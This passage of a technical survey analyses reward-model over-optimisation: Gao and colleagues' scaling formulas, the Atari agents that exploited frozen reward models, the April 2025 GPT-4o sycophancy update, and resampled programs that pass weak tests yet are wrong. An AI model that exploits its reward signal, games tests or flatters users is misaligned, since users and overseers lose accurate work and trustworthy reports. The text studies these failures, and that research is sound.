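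Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the original data.

### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. At that distance the bracket in the formula equals β, so the gold reward is β times the distance.

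| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the divergence in nats. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Beyond these points, both formulas imply that the true result is worse than it would be without optimisation.

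With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 draws per answer. A better reward model with β = 0.1 would double the peak gold reward to 2.5, but the peak would be at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion draws. With a good enough reward model, best-of-n becomes impractical long before more draws would lower the gold reward. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since it can keep moving the policy for as long as training continues.

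### What moves the peak

As the number of parameters in the reward model grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning, so the peak came later and was higher.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

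In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. This contrasts with the results of Pan and colleagues, whose larger networks were often the ones that exploited the proxy. However, the settings differ a great deal, and Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

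Divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward available at a given divergence. The researchers thought this result might depend on their training settings.

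If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold reward on average. With equal variances, half of each gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold reward. Such noise would make optimisation less effective but wouldn't make it harmful, so some other error must explain why the gold reward falls instead of just levelling off. Heavy-tailed noise is one candidate. Gao and colleagues mostly blame outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the policy might write answers far longer than any in it.

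### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed, in nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

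$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The proof assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it combines two limits. First, a policy that moves K nats from a starting point chosen without knowledge of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the rest are average in expectation because nothing is known about them. The best strategy is therefore to pick the best answer among those compared, and the best of 2M normal draws is about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean.

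In practice, the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Ten times as much data supports a budget about 2.3 nats larger. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The returns diminish sharply, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward each could achieve on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers available for each prompt. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The pattern persisted when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels.

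A curve in plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the data could not distinguish the two for the smallest proxy. The square root fit the larger proxies better. Growth is very slow under either curve, which is what matters when deciding how much data to buy. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning and with human labels.

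### The gold model is dense

Neither set of curves directly shows what happens when the true reward is sparse. A gold model gives every complete answer a graded score, and the starting policy's scores are spread around the average, so slightly better answers are always close by and the proxy can learn from nearly every comparison. In the theorem-proving task, the true reward is not graded, and the starting policy's scores are not spread around the average.

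Even the early part of the curve would have a different shape. Suppose a scorer ranks every valid proof above every failure, and best-of-n picks from attempts with a success rate of one in 1,000. The success rate would not start as nearly a straight line, as the formula d(α − βd) does.

| Draws n | Distance d | Chance that the chosen proof is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 10% |
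| 1,000 | 2.4 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | Almost 100% |

The first half of the distance brings almost no improvement, and most of the gain then arrives at once. A straight line fitted to the early results would badly underestimate the gain from further optimisation. With a flawed scorer, the true success rate over this flat stretch would not show whether the policy was moving towards valid proofs or towards convincing but invalid ones, since it is near zero in both cases.

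The gold model is also a learned model and makes errors of its own. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, it chose "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower, at −0.34. Up to this point, the example shows over-optimisation. But with 30,000 draws, it chose an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A riddle with one accepted answer has a sparse true reward, and the gold model ranked a wrong answer above the right one.

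Scores for a single question are noisy, and the clean curves appear only when scores are averaged over many questions. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It does not measure the gap between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues list as the main limitation of their work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That further gap appeared in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed its standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

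OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier and shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that gave too little weight to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

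All three kinds of misspecification fit parts of this case. Giving user approval too much weight in the total reward is misweighting, treating a thumbs-up as a measure of helpfulness is ontological misspecification, and judging a long relationship by one reply is misspecification of scope. It is less certain that this was over-optimisation in the strict sense. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no training curves, so the model may have passed a peak like the ones Gao and colleagues measured, or the new mixture of rewards may have favoured worse behaviour from the start.

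OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those that decided a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such a trial largely measures the same approval that the thumbs-up signal had rewarded. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

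## Why comparisons say little about a rare reward

A comparison helps show what earns the true reward only if one of the two outputs scores higher on it. When success is rare, most pairs consist of two failures, and a judge using the true reward cannot choose between them. Thousands of comparisons may therefore contain very little evidence about what earns the reward.

### Counting the informative pairs

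The calculation needs four assumptions. Software picks both clips of a pair at random from the policy's behaviour. A share p of all clips contain a reward, and every reward is the same size. The judge looks only at the rewards inside the two clips and reports a tie if they are equal. A pair is informative if exactly one of its clips contains a reward, and the chance of that is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The factor of 2 is there because either clip can be the one with the reward.

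Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used up to 6,800 comparisons per game in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. These are the expected numbers for 6,800 random pairs:

| Share of clips with a reward | Share of pairs that are informative | Informative pairs out of 6,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3,400 |
| 10% | 18% | 1,224 |
| 1% | 2% | 135 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 14 |

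The last row matches the theorem-proving task, where only about 14 comparisons would pair a valid proof with a failure. The formula is symmetrical, so a policy that succeeds 99% of the time also produces only 135 informative pairs. That policy has less left to learn, but its data contain little information about what failure looks like.

Human judges also make mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues found error rates of 5% to 10%. At p = 1%, about 6,665 of the pairs should be ties. If the judge wrongly prefers one clip in 10% of these, there are about 667 misleading labels and 135 informative ones, a ratio of about five to one. If the judge has to pick a winner every time, as the labellers of Ziegler and colleagues did, the ratio is nearly 50 to one.

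The harm depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose that exactly one clip in each mislabelled pair shows fast movement. If the judge's mistakes are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a difference of typically about 26 labels for or against fast movement. The true reward still stands out because all 135 informative labels favour it, although a neural network can respond to a great many features, and chance will have favoured a few of them by more than that. But if the judge makes these mistakes because fast movement looks skilful, all 667 mistaken labels favour fast movement.

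### What ties teach

Ties reduce this damage. A tie trains the reward model to give two clips the same total reward, so if the clips differ in some feature, the model learns to give that feature no reward.

Suppose one clip in every unrewarded pair shows fast movement, and the judge wrongly prefers that clip 10% of the time and reports a tie otherwise. If a tie counts as 0.5, the labels average 0.55 in favour of fast movement, and the best-fitting score for fast movement is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 per clip. If the software discarded the ties, every remaining label on these pairs would favour fast movement, and the score for fast movement could grow as large as the score for the true reward.

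Even 0.2 is enough to outweigh the real rewards. Suppose the reward model gives a rewarded clip a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance that the judge prefers it to an empty one. At p = 1%, real rewards contribute an average of 0.03 per clip. A policy that moves fast all the time gains 0.2 per clip, more than six times as much, and it can do this immediately, without finding any new rewards.

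But ties cannot show where the reward is. A reward model that gives every clip the same score fits every tie perfectly, and its average loss on any set of comparisons is log 2, or 0.693. At p = 1%, a perfect reward model has an average loss of about 0.679, only 2% lower, because its loss on each tie is still 0.693.

The loss curves of Ibarz and colleagues show that a good fit can be misleading. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, which they describe as games with sparse rewards, a high proportion of comparisons were ties, and the loss stayed fairly close to its lowest possible value. In the driving game *Enduro*, the loss was more than four times its lowest possible value, yet the agent learned to play well because the reward model had picked up the important events, such as crashes, and missed only small differences in score.

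Christiano and colleagues object that ties still provide significant information if they are not too common. In their sparse Atari games, ties were fairly frequent but never a large majority, partly because the comparisons were between clips rather than single frames. The 1% case has far more ties than that.

More recent work supports a modest role for ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses how individual ties change a model's reliance on spurious features, and selects the most useful ties from a fixed pool. *RENEW* (2026) compares keeping ties with discarding them when learning simulators of three puzzle environments from 10,000 labels, and finds small, inconsistent effects. But its ties were between equally inaccurate predictions, so the result may not carry over to rewards.

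### Reward on the wrong step

Even an informative pair doesn't show which moment in the clip earned the reward, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the sum over the clip. For example, in a five-step clip, a character runs, climbs, jumps, grabs a key and lands, and the true reward is 1 for grabbing the key. A reward model that gives 1 to the jump, or 0.2 to each step, gives the clip the same total and predicts the same choice.

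In general, two rewards r and r′ predict the same choices if, for every clip σ in the data,

$$\sum_{t \in \sigma} \big[r(s_t,a_t) - r'(s_t,a_t)\big] = c$$

with the same constant c each time. Further clips can remove the ambiguity. If a clip shows the jump without the key and ties with an empty clip, then the jump is worth nothing. But a policy that seldom gets the key may seldom make that jump at all, so the jump and the key may always appear together in the data. An agent trained on the faulty reward can then repeat the jump and ignore the key.

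Ibarz and colleagues found that their learned rewards matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. They concluded that the poorer match over short intervals makes a reward model exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed rewards.

Longer clips make this ambiguity worse but make more of the pairs informative. If rewards come at random, once in 2,500 steps on average, about 1% of 25-step clips and 10% of 250-step clips contain one. The longer clips would raise the number of informative pairs from about 135 to nearly 1,200, but each label would cover ten times as many steps. Christiano and colleagues found the same trade-off on simulated robots, where longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

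Unlimited data do not always solve the problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this for judges who never make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, given here with invented numbers, an agent can reach the exit by a one-step short cut, with a reward of −2, or by a two-step detour. The judge compares single steps and prefers either step of the detour to the short cut. That fits a reward of −0.5 per detour step, which totals −1 and makes the detour better, but it also fits −1.5 per step, which totals −3 and makes the detour worse. The judge gives the same answers in both cases, but the best route differs. The paper also shows how to build a similar example for clips of any fixed length.

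Comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, which also matters when an episode can end early. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but the agent now earns +1 per step, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from their agents, which turned each game into one continuous episode.

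### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran the closest available test of the argument. They took six games from earlier work and added *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, three games in which agents have great difficulty finding points by exploring. The judge compared randomly chosen clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Under the full schedule, the judge labelled 500 pairs before the main training and 6,300 during it. Other schedules had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels. Each agent trained for 50 million steps.

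In most runs, a program judged the clips by comparing their game scores. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning judged them. The researchers also had recordings of an expert player, and they compared agents that learned from comparisons alone, from imitating the expert alone, and from both.

In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, even though the judge was a program that read the true score. The calculation predicts this result, but the result does not prove that scarce information was the cause. Failed exploration could explain the result on its own, because agents without demonstrations do very badly in these games even when they train on the game score itself. The two problems also reinforce each other, because until an agent scores, p is zero and no comparison of its clips can show where the points are.

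Demonstrations helped greatly in both games, as well as in *Hero* and *Q\*bert*. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

The expert's play could also supply labels. In some runs, the software paired each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip from the expert and recorded the expert's as better, without asking the judge. This added 1,000 labels to the first 500 and improved results in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Without these labels, agents trained on comparisons in *Private Eye* did worse than agents that only imitated the expert. The labels worsened results in *Breakout*, where the expert played poorly.

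The learned reward did fairly well with both kinds of help. The table compares the average scores of agents trained on the learned reward with those of similar agents trained on the game score.

| Game | Learned reward | Game score | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| *Private Eye* | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |

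Comparisons can therefore teach a usable reward in a sparse game if something else first brings the agent to places where it can score. The game score is a demanding benchmark, since the judge saw less than 1% of the agent's play.

Human judges did worse than the program in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Breakout* and *Pong*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the human penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Standing still avoids death, and an agent that seldom scores loses little by it. Labelling mistakes also contributed. Adding random errors to the program's answers at rates typical of humans did little harm in most games but significantly hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This agrees with the calculation, in which a few errors among many ties outnumber the informative labels.

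Human judges also cause problems that sparsity does not explain. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside the model, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The predicted reward rose dramatically as the agents found loopholes in the model, while the game score collapsed.

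This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, unlike the lack of progress from comparisons alone. It occurred in the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had chosen because points are hard to find, which supports a link with rare rewards. But the nine games differ in many ways, so they are not a controlled test of sparsity, and the researchers describe only two of the three as sparse. They found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, because otherwise fresh labels could correct a loophole once the agent started using it.

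The endless volleys in *Pong* had a similar origin. They came from a reward model trained only on early comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues attribute them to the change in the agent's behaviour after those comparisons. The counting argument suggests why the reward model missed the value of scoring. A beginner at *Pong* constantly loses points and hardly ever wins one, so early clips show many contrasts between losing a point and not losing one, but very few that involve winning one. With such data, one would expect the agent to learn only to avoid losing points, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

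### Accurate on pairs, poor in use

Two later studies looked for causes in tasks where reward is plentiful. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each. Their clips came from an expert policy with varying amounts of added noise, so good and bad behaviour were both common. They tested the reward models on new comparisons of the same kind, used the models to train policies, and counted how often the policies completed the task.

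| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave these bad policies higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the policies cannot explain the gap. The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving it further back, and the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

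In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds. Performance improved greatly, and it fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they left in. Some changes that raised accuracy on held-out comparisons made the policy worse, so that accuracy did not reliably predict performance.

None of these experiments tests a sparse reward. In the reaching task, the true reward changes at every step with the distance to the target and the force of the movement, and distance also affects the reward in the other two tasks. The results show that a reward model can fail even with tens of thousands of informative comparisons, so the failure does not require a rare reward.

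But rarity would make the failure harder to detect. Ibarz and colleagues set aside about 37% of their comparisons for checking the reward model. At p = 1%, this held-out set would contain about 50 informative pairs. A reward model could rank all 50 correctly and still have an error rate of up to about 6% on such pairs, even before training moves the policy to new behaviour.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the frozen-model test in simpler settings, including HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is dense and nearly linear in what the robot observes and does. They varied how much the first agent practised while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the first agent performed better, but new agents trained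 on the finished reward model performed worse.

With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to these clips and so guided an untrained agent poorly, because such an agent behaves quite differently. This resembles the 99% case in the counting argument, where the data contain many successes but few comparisons between success and failure. The formula does not apply exactly, however, because HalfCheetah's reward is graded.

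McKinney and colleagues also tested a small world of two rooms, where an agent earns a reward for each step it spends in the inner room. This reward is not sparse, because an agent can collect it continually by staying inside. The first agents seldom visited the outer room, so the comparisons barely constrained its score, and single neural networks sometimes gave parts of it a higher reward than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures. The researchers caution that they used only simple rewards, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

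### Judges who reward progress

Most people would prefer a clip of a character walking towards a key to one of it walking away, even though neither clip earns a point. The counting argument leaves out such preferences because it assumes that a judge sees no difference between two clips without rewards.

Knox and colleagues make this objection precise. They contrast the usual assumption, that people compare the sums of the rewards in two clips, with the idea that people compare regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip σ is

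$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{t \in \sigma} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where V*(s) is the return that the best policy would get from state s onwards. Regret is zero if every move was the best available and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and receives −1 for each step. In a two-step clip towards the goal, the rewards sum to −2 and the agent ends three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In a two-step clip away from the goal, the rewards also sum to −2, but the agent ends seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Regret therefore distinguishes two clips with the same total reward. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) plots the true reward and the regret for a simulated robot picking objects from a bin. The true reward came mainly when the robot finished the task, whereas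 regret was spread much more evenly over time.

To test which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van must reach a destination without hitting sheep. They kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who understood the rules. The regret model predicted the choices better, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. When the difference in summed reward was held constant, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

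The regret model also needed fewer comparisons to learn rewards that produced near-optimal policies, although both methods succeeded with enough data. The conditions were favourable for judging, because the volunteers knew the true reward and had played the game themselves.

The objection is therefore strong, and the counts in the first table understate what a knowledgeable judge can provide. But it depends on the judge recognising progress. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when the judge lacks expertise, and in tasks where success is rare, there are often few people who can tell a promising failure from a hopeless one. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a less demanding model, in which the judge also considers the value of the last state and action in a clip.

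Regret also fails to distinguish between clips without rewards in some sparse tasks. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, with no discounting and no time limit, an agent can wander with zero regret, because the goal remains reachable and is worth as much as before. Regret differs between such clips only if delay lowers the return or a bad move reduces the chance of success.

Rewarding progress had mixed results in Atari games. In *Enduro*, agents rarely pass another car by random exploration. Human judges in a study by Christiano and colleagues rewarded any progress towards passing one, and the resulting agent outperformed a similar agent trained on the game score. Human judges in a study by Ibarz and colleagues also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Their preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent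 in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

### When progress is read as reward

A possible reason for such traps is that the training method treats labels about progress as labels about reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what happens if people judge by regret and the software assumes they judge by summed reward. The software then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage

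$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where Q*(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

Treating the advantage as a reward would do no harm if the software learned the advantage exactly. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policies would be the same as under the original reward. Learning might even be easier, because each action's reward would immediately show whether the action was right. They suggest this is one reason the usual method works so well in practice, even though it relies on an inaccurate picture of how people judge.

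An approximation can fail badly if it allows loops whose total reward is positive. In the task with −1 per step, the true advantage is 0 for moving towards the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for moving away. Comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the zero point, so the software might learn 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 instead and still get every comparison right. An agent five steps from the goal would then earn 7.5 by walking straight there but 500 by standing still for 1,000 steps, so it would never finish.

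Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state, without adding up values over time. In the example, that action is still to move towards the goal. The reward pits that Ibarz and colleagues describe look much like positive loops, but they did not test this explanation.

Cho and colleagues also point out that the optimal advantage scores each action as if a perfect player would take over afterwards, although the clips often come from poor players. Jumping across a gap, for example, may be the best move for an expert but a bad one for a beginner who cannot land the jump. Their method therefore records which policy produced each clip and takes that policy's later mistakes into account.

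When comparing complete answers to the same prompt, the regret model gives no more information than the summed-reward model. Knox and colleagues note that the first reduces to the second when two clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two failed proofs of one theorem therefore tie under both models. If a judge who sees only whole proofs prefers the neater failure, the reward model learns to give partial credit for neatness, which a policy can exploit. Process reward models, which score each step of a proof separately, are meant to recover the information that whole-proof comparisons miss.

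## Why an accurate scorer can be wrong about most apparent successes

Suppose the designers of the theorem-proving task overcome the shortage of informative comparisons and obtain a very good scorer that accepts or rejects each proof. It accepts every valid proof and 1% of the invalid ones, so its false positive rate is 1%. Overall, it is right 99% of the time.

The reference policy writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, so about 100 of 100,000 attempts are valid. The scorer accepts all of these, but it also accepts 999 of the 99,900 failures. Therefore, only 100 of the 1,099 accepted proofs, or about 9.1%, are valid.

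### Precision

The share of accepted outputs that are real successes is the scorer's precision. Let p be the success rate, t the share of real successes that the scorer accepts, and f the false positive rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the chance that an attempt succeeds and the scorer accepts it. The denominator adds the chance that an attempt fails and the scorer accepts it anyway. The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

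$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Before the scorer judges a proof, the odds that the proof is valid are 1 to 999. The scorer is 100 times as likely to accept a valid proof as an invalid one, so its acceptance raises the odds to 100 to 999, or about 1 to 10. Acceptance is strong evidence, but valid proofs are so rare that an accepted proof is still probably invalid. The same calculation applies when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

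The table applies the same scorer to tasks with different success rates.

| Success rate | Accuracy | Precision | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.99 |
| 30% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 50.3% | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 9.1% | 0.30 |

Accuracy hardly changes, and at the lowest success rate the all-zero proxy would beat this scorer. Correlation is more revealing. For a scorer that accepts every real success, the correlation between verdict and true reward simplifies to

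$$\rho = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times (1-f)}$$

so it falls along with precision. A high correlation on a task where success is common therefore says little about a task where success is rare. Balanced tests mislead in the same way. On a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, this scorer has a precision of 99%. Given one valid proof and one random failure, it favours the valid one 99% of the time and ties otherwise.

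For a scorer to reach 90% precision when 0.1% of attempts succeed, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 9,000. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would require the scorer to reject 27,000 failures without a mistake. Failures are plentiful when success is rare, but a person or a proof checker would have to confirm each one.

### Drawing until the scorer accepts

Drawing proofs until the scorer accepts one does not improve precision. The draws are independent, so the first accepted proof is as likely to be correct as any other accepted proof, however many draws it took.

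Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of ending up with a correct output after N draws. The rule is to pick at random among the accepted outputs, and to count it as a failure if there are none:

$$S_N = \frac{t\,p}{s}\,\big[1-(1-s)^N\big], \qquad s = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Here s is the chance that the scorer accepts a single attempt. The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that the scorer accepts at least one attempt.

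| Draws | At least one proof is valid | Scorer accepts at least one | Chosen proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 67% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 9.1% |

This scorer does about as well as a perfect one for the first few draws, because it seldom accepts anything. After 1,000 draws, drawing more improves only the perfect scorer's result.

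A false proof may also do harm. If a valid proof is worth 1 and a false one is worth −c, an accepted proof is worth 0.091 − 0.909c on average. When c exceeds 0.1, this average is negative and the best number of draws is zero.

The formula does not cover cases where the scorer gives graded scores and a selection rule keeps the highest-scoring outputs. Precision then depends on the scorer's errors at the top of its range, and may be higher or lower than its average across the range.

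### Producing a rare answer and recognising it

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this gap with models that are now old. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At least one final answer was correct for 98.44% of the problems, up from 82.9% with 100 draws.

The researchers then tried three ways of choosing one answer without knowing the solution. They took the most common answer, took the answer that a reward model scored highest, or held a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. When the number of draws rose from 100 to 10,000, the largest improvement among these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

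A majority vote cannot find a rare correct answer, because it returns the most common one. The reward model could in principle have found it, and had scored well on the reasoning part of a public leaderboard. For formal proofs, the gap between producing correct answers and identifying them disappears, because a proof checker accepts all valid proofs and nothing else. The experiment shows that a model can produce correct answers long before anyone can identify them. It does not give a false positive rate, because none of the three methods accepts or rejects individual answers.

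### Programs that pass weak tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied a scorer that either accepts or rejects each program. Language models wrote short programs for HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of simple coding tasks with a few tests each. These original tests served as the scorer, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the many tests added in later versions of the collections. The study used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

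One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contain only whole numbers, so the program passed them but failed the added tests.

With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy on a task would equal the share of its passing programs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues averaged this limit over all tasks and found that it was lower for weaker models, as expected from the formula for precision. For several models, the limit was below the stronger GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt per task, so no number of attempts would let them match it.

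The researchers also penalised mistakes. A correct program scored 1, finding no passing program scored 0, and a passing but incorrect program incurred a penalty of between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computing. At a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. At low penalties, the best limit was much higher for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

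### Why late successes are more suspect

Further attempts do not change precision on a single task, but they make accepted programs less reliable across a collection because tasks differ in difficulty. Programs for easy tasks pass within an attempt or two, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where the success rate is lower.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the incorrect ones. Those values give the following results.

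| Attempt on which a program first passes | Chance beforehand that the task is hard | Share of these programs that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

Precision stays at 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, and only the mix of the two changes. If an incorrect program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worth making, because it gives a correct program 26% of the time and an incorrect one 19% of the time, but the third is not, because those rates are then 15% and 21%.

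The same thing can happen to training data. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, study a method in which a model answers each mathematics problem N times and a program compares the final answers with a reference. Training uses pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, so a problem enters the training set only if it produces both. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

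$$1-\text{precision} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p+(1-p)\,f}$$

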